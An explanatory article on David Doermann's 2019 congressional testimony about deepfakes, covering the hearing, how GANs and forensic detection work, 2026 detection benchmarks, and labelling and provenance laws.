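# David Doermann's June 2019 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee on deepfakes

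## The hearing, the witness and the state of deepfakes in June 2019

On 13 June 2019 David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, testified about deepfakes before the US House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) so that a person seems to do or say something they did not. At DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Doermann had started MediFor, a programme to detect manipulated images and video automatically. The committee presented the session as the first House hearing devoted specifically to deepfakes and other synthetic media, meaning images, video, audio or text that software generates wholly or in part.

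Doermann submitted written testimony, *Statement for the Record* (2019), and delivered a shorter, partly rewritten version at the hearing. The official transcript, the House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), contains the spoken version and his answers to members' questions. The two texts overlap heavily, but the written testimony has a passage on where the technology came from that he did not read out, and only the transcript has his detailed answers on how well detection worked.

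### The session

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, chaired the hearing. Devin Nunes was the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. The two men had held each other's posts until the Democrats took the House. The committee met in public from 9:00 to 11:15 a.m. in the Longworth House Office Building and discussed only unclassified matters. Schiff apologised that some colleagues were groggy after working until 1 a.m. or, in a few cases, nearly until dawn.

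Schiff began with a worry from the 2016 election. When Russia was stealing and releasing documents, he had feared that it would slip forgeries in among the real ones, where nobody could easily rebut them. Deepfakes, in his account, opened the same possibility for video and sound. He then played a few short clips:

- From Bloomberg Businessweek, a software clone of a journalist's voice, with which the journalist fooled his own mother into thinking he had a virus.
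- From Quartz, a "puppet master" video, in which the maker controls the head movements of the target.
- From CNN, an item on the work of Hany Farid, a digital-forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, with Senator Elizabeth Warren's face swapped onto the comedian Kate McKinnon. (Schiff conceded that McKinnon looks a lot like Warren to begin with.)
- Four portraits, of which Schiff asked the room to pick out the real ones. None was real.

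He told the members that even these were not the state of the art. They were all demonstrations, so they are good evidence of what the software could do in 2019, but not of how often people used it to deceive.

Nunes spoke for less than a minute, and the four witnesses followed. Jack Clark, policy director of the AI company OpenAI, said AI was accelerating an old problem and wanted the government to measure the technology's progress using openly published research. Doermann spoke second. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, stressed the harm deepfakes were already doing to individuals, especially women and minorities. She saw a modest role for law, including conditions on platforms' immunity from lawsuits. Clint Watts, who studied influence operations at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, expected Russia and China to use deepfakes against Americans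 and urged the government to prepare fast, factual rebuttals.

Fourteen members then asked questions in five-minute turns. They spent much of the time on free speech and the duties of platforms, which were Citron's area of expertise. Doermann got most of the questions about detection, and Schiff asked him the last questions of the morning.

### Why the committee took it up then

Three weeks earlier, a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had gone viral. It showed her speaking at a Center for American Progress event on 22 May. Harwell (2019) reported in the Washington Post article *‘Sexist’ videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral* that someone had slowed the footage to about 75 per cent of its original speed and apparently adjusted the pitch to keep her voice from deepening. The changes made her sound drunk. One copy, on the Facebook page Politics WatchDog,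 had more than 2.3 million views by the morning of 24 May.

The manipulated Nancy Pelosi video was a cheapfake, meaning media altered by simple editing, without AI. Schiff used that word when he described it to the committee. He brought it up because it had spread so far and because the companies had disagreed about what to do. YouTube removed versions of it for violating company policy. Facebook left it up but reduced its distribution in the newsfeed after outside fact-checkers rated it false. *Manipulated Nancy Pelosi video may be a sign of things to come* (Ferran, Gallagher and Parkinson, 2019) reports that Twitter declined to comment and that at least one copy stayed online there.

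Accounts of this episode often confuse two videos. President Trump tweeted a Fox Business compilation of moments when Pelosi stumbled over words, but on the day of the hearing Beavers (2019), in *House Intel to take first major deep dive into threat of 'deepfakes'*, mistakenly wrote in The Hill that he had amplified the slowed video on Twitter. For the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Valverde (2019), in *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech*, compared the compilation with other footage of the same event and found that nobody had altered her voice, though the editing was plainly hostile.

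The second video in the news was a deepfake of Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who appeared to boast of controlling "billions of people's stolen data" and to thank Spectre, the villains' organisation in the James Bond films. Two artists, Bill Posters and Daniel Howe, made it with technology startups, including CannyAI, for an installation at the Sheffield Doc/Fest in Britain. PolitiFact established that they started from a genuine address Zuckerberg had recorded in 2017. Gizmodo noted that an actor impersonated his voice, so only the picture was synthetic. On the morning of the hearing, the Associated Press' *‘Deepfakes,’ manipulated videos under scrutiny by House committee* (2019) reported Facebook's announcement that it would treat the clip like any other misinformation on Instagram and leave it up. Representative Rick Crawford asked at the hearing whether that was wise. Citron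 thought the Pelosi video should have come down but that this one should stay, because it was satire and had started a useful argument.

Neither of the two videos that everyone had in mind was a deepfake meant to fool the public, but the witnesses did know of deepfakes meant to do harm. Citron described the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist whose face someone had put into a pornographic video in April 2018. The video reached phones across India, and others posted her home address alongside rape threats. Ayyub withdrew from online platforms for months. Watts pointed to an Associated Press story, published hours earlier, about a synthetic portrait on LinkedIn that was apparently part of an espionage operation. On this evidence, deepfakes in mid-2019 were already doing serious damage to private people and had some use in spying, while large-scale political deception was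 still a prediction.

In January 2019, the Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, had told the Senate that adversaries would probably try to use deepfakes in influence campaigns against the United States. With a presidential election due in November 2020, Schiff wanted social media companies to adopt policies at once, "not in 2021". He had told Beavers that if 20 million people see a fake and 15 million later hear that it is one, 5 million stay misled.

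### Doermann and MediFor

Doermann came to the subject from document analysis. He had been on the research faculty of the University of Maryland since 1993, where he directed a laboratory that developed ways to extract information from scanned pages, images, video and audio. DARPA's *Dr. David Doermann*, an archived staff page, dates his arrival at the agency to April 2014. He told the committee that the opportunity came in late 2013, which presumably refers to the offer. He took over two existing programmes, one on understanding noisy speech and one on reading and translating foreign text, and arrived with a plan for "next-generation forensic media technologies", according to UMIACS's *Doermann Joins DARPA as Program Manager*, a notice from his Maryland institute.

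That plan became MediFor, which DARPA announced in September 2015. Analysts at the time checked suspicious pictures largely by eye and experience, which DARPA called "more art than science", as quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA wants better detection of doctored images* (2015). The article also describes a doctored Iranian photograph of a 2008 missile test that ran on American front pages before anyone exposed it. DARPA's *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), an October notice about the call for proposals, lists Doermann as the point of contact.

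According to DARPA's *Media Forensics* programme page, the agency wanted a single platform that would automatically detect manipulations, give details of how they were done, and reason about the overall integrity of an image or video, so that an analyst could decide whether to rely on it. The researchers looked for several kinds of inconsistency. The Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023) distinguishes digital integrity (whether the pixels are consistent with each other), physical integrity (whether the scene is consistent with the laws of physics) and semantic integrity (whether the content is consistent with other sources). For example, a shadow that falls the wrong way is a physical inconsistency, even if the pixels show no sign of manipulation.

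DARPA's page lists the programme as complete but gives no dates. *Media Forensics Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Fiscus and Guan, 2020) dates it from 2017 to 2020, with a first test dataset in 2016. Fiscus and Guan worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran the programme's evaluations. The Congressional Research Service says the programme ended in fiscal year 2021, which began in October 2020, so the two accounts agree if the work finished between October and December 2020. A successor programme, Semantic Forensics, built on some of the research (DARPA, 2021).

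Doermann did not stay for most of this. The University at Buffalo's *UB launches artificial intelligence institute* (2018) reports that the university launched the institute in September 2018 and recruited him to direct it. By that December another manager, Matt Turek, was speaking to the press as head of the DARPA programme. At the hearing, Doermann was careful to say that he no longer represented DARPA. When Schiff asked about a numerical scale for manipulation, one of MediFor's goals, he answered that he did not know whether the programme had achieved it: "I left partway through the program." His testimony is therefore first-hand on why MediFor existed and how its designers saw the problem, but he was speaking as a well-connected outsider about what its software could do in June 2019.

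### Generative adversarial networks

In his written statement, Doermann traced the change in the technology to a 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, or GANs. He wrote that before the paper, people had many tools for manipulating pictures by hand, but within a few years they had tools that could manipulate and create them automatically. His spoken opening mentioned "generative networks" only in passing.

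The paper was by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Their method trains two neural networks against each other. One, the generator, produces images. The other, the discriminator, tries to tell those images from real ones. Training repeats four steps:

1. The generator takes in a string of random numbers and turns it into an image.
2. The discriminator takes in real images from a training collection along with generated ones, and gives each a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real.
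3. The training program adjusts the discriminator so that real images score higher and generated ones lower.
4. It then adjusts the generator so that the discriminator scores the generator's images higher.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each forcing the other to improve. In mathematical form the contest is

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

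Here $D(x)$ is the score of a real image $x$, $G(z)$ is the generator's image from random numbers $z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many examples. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image the score $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+p_g)$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ measure how likely that image is among the real images and among the generated ones. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, the two are equal, so every score is ½ and the discriminator does no better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the only solution of the game.

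The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, so its guarantee does not extend to real ones. The 2014 results were also modest. They consisted of handwritten digits, faces and small photographs of objects, which the paper rated as "at least competitive" with the better existing methods. That fits Doermann's recollection that early output was "ho-hum" and well short of what a person could do by hand. The lasting contribution was the training signal. The discriminator learns from examples what makes a face look real and passes corrections back to the generator, so nobody has to write the criteria down. *Generative Models* (2026) still presents this as the point of the method, which turns an intractable statistical problem into an ordinary classification task.

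GANs also matter to forensic scientists because the generator improves by learning to fool a detector, the discriminator. Someone could replace the discriminator with a forensic tool, and Doermann warned the committee that some of the mechanisms that create fakes also hide the traces they leave.

Doermann told Representative Terri Sewell that the initial paper behind deepfakes appeared after MediFor had started, and that the programme then adapted. The GAN paper, however, came out in 2014, more than a year before DARPA announced MediFor. He had just explained that he was using "deepfakes" for a particular technology with its own software, so he probably meant some later work on face-swapping, but he did not name it.

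### Trace evidence

Doermann used the term "trace evidence" for the statistical marks that a camera, an edit or a generator leaves in a file. Software can look for these marks even when a viewer notices nothing. Camera sensors, for instance, have small irregularities that act as a fingerprint, and the task in one of the MediFor evaluations was to determine whether a picture came from the camera that someone claimed had taken it.

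The Pelosi video is a simpler example. If an editor slows a clip to 75 per cent of its speed, three original frames have to fill the time of four. Software that keeps the frame rate constant needs a fourth frame, and the easiest way to get one is to repeat an existing frame. Matthew Stamm of Drexel University, one of the experts whom Valverde consulted, found duplicate frames in the Facebook copy, in a number and arrangement that were unlikely in an original recording. Siwei Lyu, then at the University at Albany, compared the soundtrack with C-SPAN's recording of the event and found signs of stretching. (Lyu now directs the Buffalo institute that Doermann used to lead [University at Buffalo, *Siwei Lyu named director of Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science*, 2026].) The experts cautioned that such marks show that a file has changed, but that it is harder to prove someone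 changed it on purpose, since poor streaming or re-encoding can also distort a recording.

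## The dangers he described and his account of detection

Doermann's two texts describe three dangers: a novice making a convincing fake overnight, an adversary fabricating a whole event, and people dismissing genuine recordings as fake. In his spoken opening, he read out only the passage on the fabricated event in full and did not mention the dismissal of genuine recordings. The novice came up again when a member asked about off-the-shelf software.

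### A novice with a home computer

In his written statement, Doermann imagined a high school student who downloads free software, runs it on an ordinary desktop computer with a graphics card, and by morning has high-quality video or audio of a chosen person. He told Representative Crawford much the same, adding that a student who played video games would already own the graphics card. In 2019 the user had to collect data and leave the computer to train on it overnight.

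Users no longer need to train a model themselves. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video generators to build a test set of five-second fake clips. The three open-source generators needed no training by the user and took roughly 3, 12 and 33 minutes per clip on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor with 141 gigabytes of memory. A gaming computer would be slower. The four commercial generators required no special hardware, only a paid account on one website, and the providers refused just six requests. However, the researchers left out podium and press-room scenes on the commercial systems because of platform restrictions.

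Doermann was right about the novice, and if anything he overestimated the effort. He did not describe a novice who rents a company's computer, which gives the company a chance to refuse the request. *DF26* is better evidence of realism than of impersonation, since many of its clips start from a written description and show nobody in particular. Hany Farid, the forensics specialist whose work Schiff had shown the committee, described an example of impersonation in Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*. A lawyer working with Farid on a sensitive case got a call that Farid had not made, from his number and in his voice. The lawyer only later grew suspicious and rang him back.

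### A whole event, fabricated

At DARPA, Doermann had lost sleep over the possibility of an invented event with plenty of evidence behind it: images of the scene from different angles, video that seemed to come from different devices, and text arriving through several media. He feared that it could cause unrest or retaliation before anyone countered it, and thought such an event was "not very far in the future".

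This is worse than one good fake because it defeats the usual way of checking. Doermann told Schiff that people who see a startling video will need confirmation from other sources. Someone who also fabricates those sources can supply that confirmation. Representative Jim Himes raised a similar problem with a proposal from Watts, who wanted the government to answer false rumours about a military base by turning on the cameras there. Himes said that an adversary could fake the camera feed as well, and that intelligence agencies might be unable to trust their own footage. Watts replied that the feed would need digital verification of its date, time and location, which was "not quite there yet".

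The war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in late February 2026 is the closest recent case. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*, within days AI-generated video of missiles hitting the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln was spreading on TikTok, and fabricated footage of downed American jets was circulating on Facebook and Instagram. The volume and the spread across platforms match what Doermann described, but these were separate false claims about a real war, not several views of one invented event. The case supports his forecast of what adversaries would be able to make, but the bombing came before the fakes, so they cannot have provoked it.

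Trouble did follow for the people who check videos. Saslow's New York Times profile, *The World's Leading Deepfake Expert No Longer Trusts His Own Eyes*, describes Farid reviewing dozens of convincing fake videos of bombings, plane crashes, fires and executions in a few days. Then strangers sent him a video that seemed to show an American-made missile hitting an Iranian elementary school. Farid was nearly certain it was fake too. The strike was real, whether or not that clip was authentic. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports that a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

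### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

Doermann's written statement deals with people who exploit honest suspicion like Farid's. He wrote that democracy faces a serious threat if someone can call any recording false and the public believes them unless the recording is "proven to be true". He feared this would shift the burden of proof, since normally a person who disputes a recording has to give a reason.

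Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron had already named the advantage this gives a wrongdoer: the liar's dividend. At the hearing it was Schiff, Representative Sewell and Citron who discussed it. Citron thought it had already been paid out. She cited President Trump's later denials of the *Access Hollywood* tape and of remarks in a television interview with Lester Holt, neither of which required anyone to make a deepfake. She also worried that news organisations would sit on real evidence for fear that it was fake. (Trump's response to the school strike was a different kind of denial. He suggested that another country might have fired the Tomahawk, not that the video was false.)

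*The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments that tested whether the tactic works. More than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real scandals followed by hypothetical responses from the politician. Some responses stressed that nobody could know what was true any more, while others blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally. Both kinds of false denial raised support for the politician, among opponents as well as supporters, and did better than apologising or staying silent.

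The denials worked when people read about the scandal but mostly failed when they saw video of it. Doermann had written about audio and video, so the experiments confirm the mechanism but not, at the time, in the form he feared. If the denials failed because people still thought video was hard to fake, they could start to work once people stop believing that. The study first appeared online in early 2024, before any of the generators in *DF26*, which all date from July 2025 or later.

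### Westling's objection

Jeffrey Westling, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in a written statement to the House Intelligence Committee that deepfakes were not a new kind of problem. He mainly compared them to Photoshop. In 1990, *Newsweek* predicted that governments with something to hide would no longer need to worry about photographers. Instead, Westling wrote, people laughed at clumsy edits, scandals over doctored magazine covers taught readers what the software could do, and news organisations adopted codes of ethics to win back trust. He expected people to adapt to faked video in the same way and thought Congress should use education to help them adapt faster, though he accepted that people would be harmed in the meantime.

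He also doubted that realism mattered much, because people judge a post by who shared it and whether it fits what they already believe. He cited an experiment in which almost 30 per cent of subjects came to "remember", wholly or partly, an event that researchers had only described to them, which suggests that a deepfake adds little to a false story.

The Pelosi video supports him on this, since a clip that had merely been slowed down reached millions. Doermann also supports him to some extent, writing that people kept sharing fakes after others had discredited them and that many no longer cared whether their news was true. The two differed on whether the public would adapt by itself.

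The Photoshop comparison is weaker. Westling relied partly on deepfakes being poor, with mistakes "obvious to the naked eye", and that is no longer a safe assumption. To show that belief can override evidence, he also described Trump supporters who insisted on a large inauguration crowd in 2017 despite video and side-by-side photographs, but video could serve as a check on photographs only because it was harder to fake. When Photoshop made photographs doubtful, people could still turn to video, and it is not obvious what they can turn to when video is doubtful too. Westling would have them rely on the publisher's reputation, which is reasonable for a newspaper but does not help much with a clip from a stranger's phone.

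### What detection could do in 2019

Members repeatedly asked Doermann whether software could detect deepfakes, and his answer is spread across several exchanges in the transcript. Himes asked whether undetectable deepfakes were one, two, five or ten years away. Doermann said there was a risk of such content but gave no date. Sewell complained that Doermann had not really answered.

He then told her that "point solutions" existed, meaning detectors that work on one kind of manipulation or on the output of one program. In his opening statement he had explained that these worked because deepfake developers had concentrated on fooling the eye. The developers had not yet tried to hide the traces in the file, but he expected that they eventually would.

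When Representative Will Hurd asked what the software looks at, Doermann mentioned metadata, the compression method and the residue left when someone edits an image and compresses it again. Compression saves space by rounding off fine detail, and a patch pasted in from another file has often been rounded differently from its surroundings. Compression can also destroy evidence. As Doermann told Himes, a very low-resolution copy can lose the camera's fingerprint and much of the other trace evidence, and a forger needs no special skill to make one.

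Doermann told Representative André Carson more bluntly that there was no general solution and no gatekeeper that could run completely automatically. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement to Sewell that, given a particular video, he could tell "with high confidence" whether it was fake. The two statements agree only if the video came from software that a point solution covered and had not lost too much information in copying.

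Citron told the committee that "we really can't detect it" and that she did not expect this to change. Neither she nor Doermann remarked on the contradiction between their accounts. She was talking about platforms filtering out deepfakes before anyone sees them, whereas he was talking about an expert examining one suspect file. They largely agreed about filtering, since he also said that nobody had a complete automatic filter. As a general statement about detection in 2019, hers was too strong.

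### What "at scale" means

Doermann told Sewell that "the problem is doing it at scale". With the right hardware, he said, checking one video took 15 or 20 minutes. Suppose a platform receives a million videos a day (a round number for illustration), each needing 15 minutes on a machine that handles one at a time:

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 15 \text{ minutes}}{1{,}440 \text{ minutes per day}} \approx 10{,}400 \text{ machines}$$

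They would have to run constantly. At 20 minutes per video the number rises to about 13,900.

A very large company could buy that many machines, so cost alone does not make the task impossible. The delay is harder to fix with money. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), a summary of the Times profile, reports that Farid told a class that the half-life of an average social media post is under 90 seconds. "Within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over," he said. One of Doermann's checks takes about that long, so anyone who waits for a video to look suspicious before analyzing it will usually finish too late.

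### Detection in 2026

*DF26* tests both people and software. Shykula and colleagues collected 271 real clips, each showing one person speaking straight to camera, in a studio interview or at an official event. An AI model wrote a description of each clip, and video generators made matching fakes from the descriptions. The open-source generators also made versions that started from the real clip's first frame. The resulting 2,420 fakes resemble the real clips in subject and setting, so a detector cannot identify them just by noticing a different kind of scene. None of the clips has sound.

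An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged clips from *DF26* and two other collections. They correctly identified 76.0 per cent of the real *DF26* clips and 52.6 per cent of the fakes. In the other two collections, they identified 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of the fakes.

The researchers call 52.6 per cent barely above chance, which is a little harsh. Someone who could not tell real clips from fake ones, and called 76 per cent of them all real, would catch only 24 per cent of the fakes. The volunteers did better than that overall, but not on every generator. They caught about three quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0. When the open-source LTX 2.3 started from a real first frame, they caught 25.2 per cent, about what they would catch if they could see no difference.

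The researchers then tested nine recent detectors and measured them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake clip a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent, and guessing scores 50. The nine detectors scored between 75.6 and 94.3 on Celeb-DF++, one of the other collections, and between 44.0 and 69.7 on *DF26*. The detector that scored 94.3 on Celeb-DF++ scored 49.8 on *DF26*.

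Most of these detectors still behave like point solutions. One scored 92.9 on clips that the generator Wan 2.2 made from text, but 26.7 on clips from Google's Veo 3.1. A score that far below 50 means the detector usually rated the fakes as more genuine than the real clips.

Doermann had predicted that detectors would become less effective, in part because forgers would learn to hide their traces. In *DF26*, new kinds of fake defeated most of the nine detectors without forgers needing to hide their traces. The developers had trained all nine on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces, while the new generators create the whole scene.

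That also means the scores understate what detection could do with better training material. The researchers retrained the best detector on clips from a single open-source generator and tested it on types of scene it had not trained on:

| Training material | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Average, all generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 66.5 | 71.0 | 76.6 | 76.0 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 96.8 | 69.9 | 95.6 | 82.3 |
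| Wan 2.2 | 88.5 | 50.6 | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| LTX 2.3 | 74.7 | 65.5 | 73.0 | 72.3 |

Training on HunyuanVideo greatly improved detection for two commercial generators absent from the training data, but didn't help with Kling. Training on LTX made the average worse. Traces can therefore carry over from one generator to another, but it is hard to predict which ones will. Three of the original detectors also scored between 79.5 and 83.8 on the LTX clips that the volunteers could not tell from real ones, so Doermann's basic idea that software can find marks the eye misses still holds.

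His written warning in 2019 that soon "even the trained eye" would fail has also held up. Farid has perhaps the best-trained eye there is, and by June 2026 he had begun to fail his own tests. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said in the Times profile. A reprint of it, The New York Times' *In the age of A.I., Hany Farid is struggling*, includes a forecast that human vision will be "utterly useless" for spotting fakes within a year or two, which is the kind of date Himes had wanted. The introduction to a radio interview the next month, Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), adds that fakes now evade tools he created. Farid has a company that sells detection, so his alarm calls for some caution. But he also told his students that he remained confident in his own investigations, given time, which is close to Doermann's position in 2019.

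Farid told Scientific American that his company builds its tools to look for traces it expects to survive recompression and resizing. This would answer part of Doermann's worry about compression, though the interview gives no error rates.

### Scores and cases that stay open

It is still unclear whether MediFor ever produced a reliable version of the numerical score that Schiff had asked Doermann about.

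Doermann told Representative Will Hurd that he disliked the word "authentication" because practically everything online has been cropped or adjusted. He preferred to say that a file had been modified and then ask how much the change mattered. Adding a flower next to someone matters less than replacing the person's face. The standard also depends on how the file will be used. In court, he said, the FBI could lose its credibility if a single pixel had been changed, while a grainy, heavily compressed surveillance video might still be useful in an investigation.

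Schiff asked whether the best possible answer would one day be a percentage, such as a 75 per cent likelihood of forgery. Even that would be hard to give, because the right percentage depends on how common fakes are. A hypothetical detector might catch 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flag 5 per cent of real videos. If 1 per cent of a million videos are fake, it flags 9,000 fakes and 49,500 real videos, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged videos are fake. If half of the million are fake, which is Farid's estimate for widely viewed online content according to CBS News, about 95 per cent of the flagged videos are fake.

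Doermann agreed with Schiff that some cases would remain unresolved after experts had done all they could. He compared these to a trial in which each side has its own expert and nothing is definitive. Farid, who testifies in such trials, names the particular artefact he looked for and shows the judge that it is there, rather than asking the judge to trust a computer's verdict.

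## His recommendations and the objections they met

Doermann's written statement made three proposals: tools for individuals to check content, automatic detection before content spreads, including warning labels, and pressure on social media companies. According to the House Intelligence Committee's transcript, a button on every post, a delay before posting and open publication of tools came up only when members questioned him. He offered no draft law and told Representative Joaquin Castro that he was neither a lawyer nor a policymaker. Many of the objections concerned details he had left open.

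### Checking tools for individuals and the press

Doermann wrote that people should have ways to "verify or prove" an item that fails their "sniff test". At the hearing he said they should also have a way to report it, and that the press, social media sites and anyone else who shares content should have the same tools. He was thinking partly of reporters embedded with troops, who have to decide whether to report an atrocity that someone shows them on a phone.

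When Representative Mike Quigley asked what small businesses and private people could do, Doermann suggested a button on every social media post and every text message with a video attached. Pressing it would gather what others already knew about the item, such as where it came from and whether some organisation had vetted it. The user would then decide what to believe.

Doermann said that a few weeks before the hearing he had seen a surreal picture taken before a tornado in Maryland and assumed it was an old one from the Midwest. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, and some further research showed that it was real and had been taken "practically in my backyard". Because such tools can help confirm that a genuine picture is real, they could also help against the liar's dividend.

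Representative Denny Heck doubted that people would bother to check what they saw. A member of his own family had shared a false story about lavish pensions for members of Congress, which a minute on the fact-checking site Snopes could have corrected. He added that people with a political motive would attack Snopes. Doermann replied later in the hearing that the information should be attached to the post so that nobody had to look for it. This would help people who don't bother to check, but not those who distrust the fact-checker, and it would move most of the work from the individual to the platform.

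Two other witnesses saw different limits to detection tools. Clark, a former journalist, said that checking was slow and expensive and that most news organisations would not adopt the tools unless someone paid. Citron pointed out that detection does little to help a woman when a Google search for her name brings up a deepfake sex video, because employers will see the video anyway.

Since 2 August 2026, the California AI Transparency Act has required companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free public tool that recognises their own output. In the European Union, 82 companies have agreed to build one under a code of practice. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, examined thirteen companies with the human rights organisation WITNESS. Its article *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports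 that seven appeared to have no public tool. Of the other six, only one company's tool identified all the test images from its own generator.

Even if such tools worked perfectly, each would solve only part of the problem. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reviewed five and found that four recognise only material made with their own company's software. The fifth, Nvidia's, is more general, but its full version is for newsrooms and other professionals. Someone with a suspicious clip therefore has to guess which company's software made it or try one tool after another, and if they all find nothing, the clip may still be fake.

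California's next step is closer to Doermann's button. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, explains that from 1 January 2027 large platforms must let users inspect a post's provenance data, which is information attached to a file about its origin and later changes. The text in ETO's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* requires an interface that shows whether such data exist and which AI system or camera created the file. The interface will have no provenance data to show if someone has removed them. Doermann's button would also have retrieved other people's checks.

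### Upload screening and the delay

Doermann's second proposal was to run detection at "the front end of the distribution pipeline", because analysing content only after it had been questioned was not enough. He recalled to Himes that Facebook had hired 30,000 people to review content, and said that if software examined each upload in advance, those reviewers would already have a report when a question arose. Most uploads of a viral video are copies of it. He thought companies could recognise the copies by a shared signature and pass decisions on to each other, as security firms do with malware, so that one slow analysis could serve for thousands of posts.

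Representative Brad Wenstrup suggested slowing things down on social media, and Doermann agreed. He said that broadcasters delay live programmes by 7 or 15 seconds, and that "there is no reason why things have to be instantaneous" on social media either. Platforms could use the delay to decide whether a post needed a label. He added that companies already made this kind of effort against child pornography and human trafficking, and that manipulated media was "a little bit more in the middle".

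Twitter rejected the idea the same day. The company said that triaging every tweet was neither scalable nor realistic, according to Ferran and Gallagher's (2019) ABC News report, *After manipulated Zuckerberg, Pelosi videos, lawmakers grasp for 'deepfake' answers*.

The comparison with broadcasting is weak because a broadcaster has one feed and a producer who can cut it, and a seven-second delay is enough to catch a swear word. Doermann never said how long a delay he wanted, but he estimated that checking a video would take 15 to 20 minutes. A delay that long would hold back everyone's posts, including those of people filming an emergency. Twitter's objection is strong against having people review every post but weaker against automatic matching of copies.

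False alarms are a bigger problem than speed, and they also make it hard to give a percentage score. If 1,000 of a million uploaded videos are fake, a detector that catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine videos will flag 50,900 videos. Under 2 per cent of those will be fake.

Doermann made the same point himself when he testified again in November 2023, to a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee. He said that with so much data even an algorithm that worked 99.9 per cent of the time would make false alarms "almost prohibitive", according to the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024), the official transcript. He put real detectors at "85 percent maybe". The table applies both figures to the same million uploads, assuming that each detector is equally accurate on fake and genuine videos:

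| Accuracy | Fakes flagged | Genuine videos flagged | Share of flagged videos that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 850 | 149,850 | 0.6% |
| 95% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 999 | 50% |

How much this matters depends on what happens to a flagged video. If the platform blocks it, the 95 per cent detector blocks about 50 honest users' videos for every fake it stops. If the video goes to a human reviewer, the same detector is a real help, because it cuts the number of videos to review from a million to about 51,000. The detector's errors are therefore a much smaller problem for Doermann's plan for reviewers' reports than for automatic filtering, although he asked for both.

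Watts proposed a more limited version, in which platforms would send a video to human reviewers when its sharing suddenly accelerated, for instance at 4,000 shares in ten minutes, and would give priority to anything that touched on violence or elections. Platforms would not have to check every post, but the first few thousand people would see the fake. Citron also wanted platforms to act after publication.

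### Warning labels

Doermann wanted any manipulated content that a platform left up to carry a warning that it was "not real or not authentic or not what it is purported to be". He did not mind whether people or machines made the decision.

Heck asked who would be responsible for the labelling. Citron first suggested the creator, as with political advertisements, whose sponsors have to identify themselves. She then conceded that American law could not reach a creator abroad, and said that platforms might label fakes if detection ever became good enough. She also thought a label would not be enough for some defamatory fakes, because people would believe the lie anyway. Clark expected only "a tiny minority" of those who had seen the Pelosi video to learn that someone had doctored it, but he was referring to later corrections. A label that is there from the start reaches everyone who sees the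 post.

By 2023 Doermann himself had doubts about compulsory disclosure. When Representative William Timmons proposed it, Doermann answered that people who were already making abusive images would not obey a rule requiring them to mark those images. Spencer Overton, a law professor on the same panel, said in its favor that courts accept disclosure rules under the First Amendment more readily than outright restrictions.

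Several governments now require some form of disclosure. Under the EU's AI Act, businesses and others who use AI professionally have had to disclose their deepfakes since 2 August 2026, with a lighter duty for evident satire and art. The makers of generators had until 2 December to make their output detectable. California's law also took effect on 2 August, according to Duane Morris' *From Disclosure to Detection* (2026). It requires large AI companies to build provenance disclosures into the images, video and audio their systems produce. India, China and New York require labels on some advertisements, according to Rijo's *AI disclosure label* (2026). The United States has no general federal labelling law.

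Most of these rules depend on platforms reading the marks and showing them to users. In March 2026, for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. The shares that got a label were:

- LinkedIn and Pinterest, 67 per cent each
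- YouTube, about 50 per cent
- TikTok, about a third
- Instagram, 15 of 105 images, or 14 per cent

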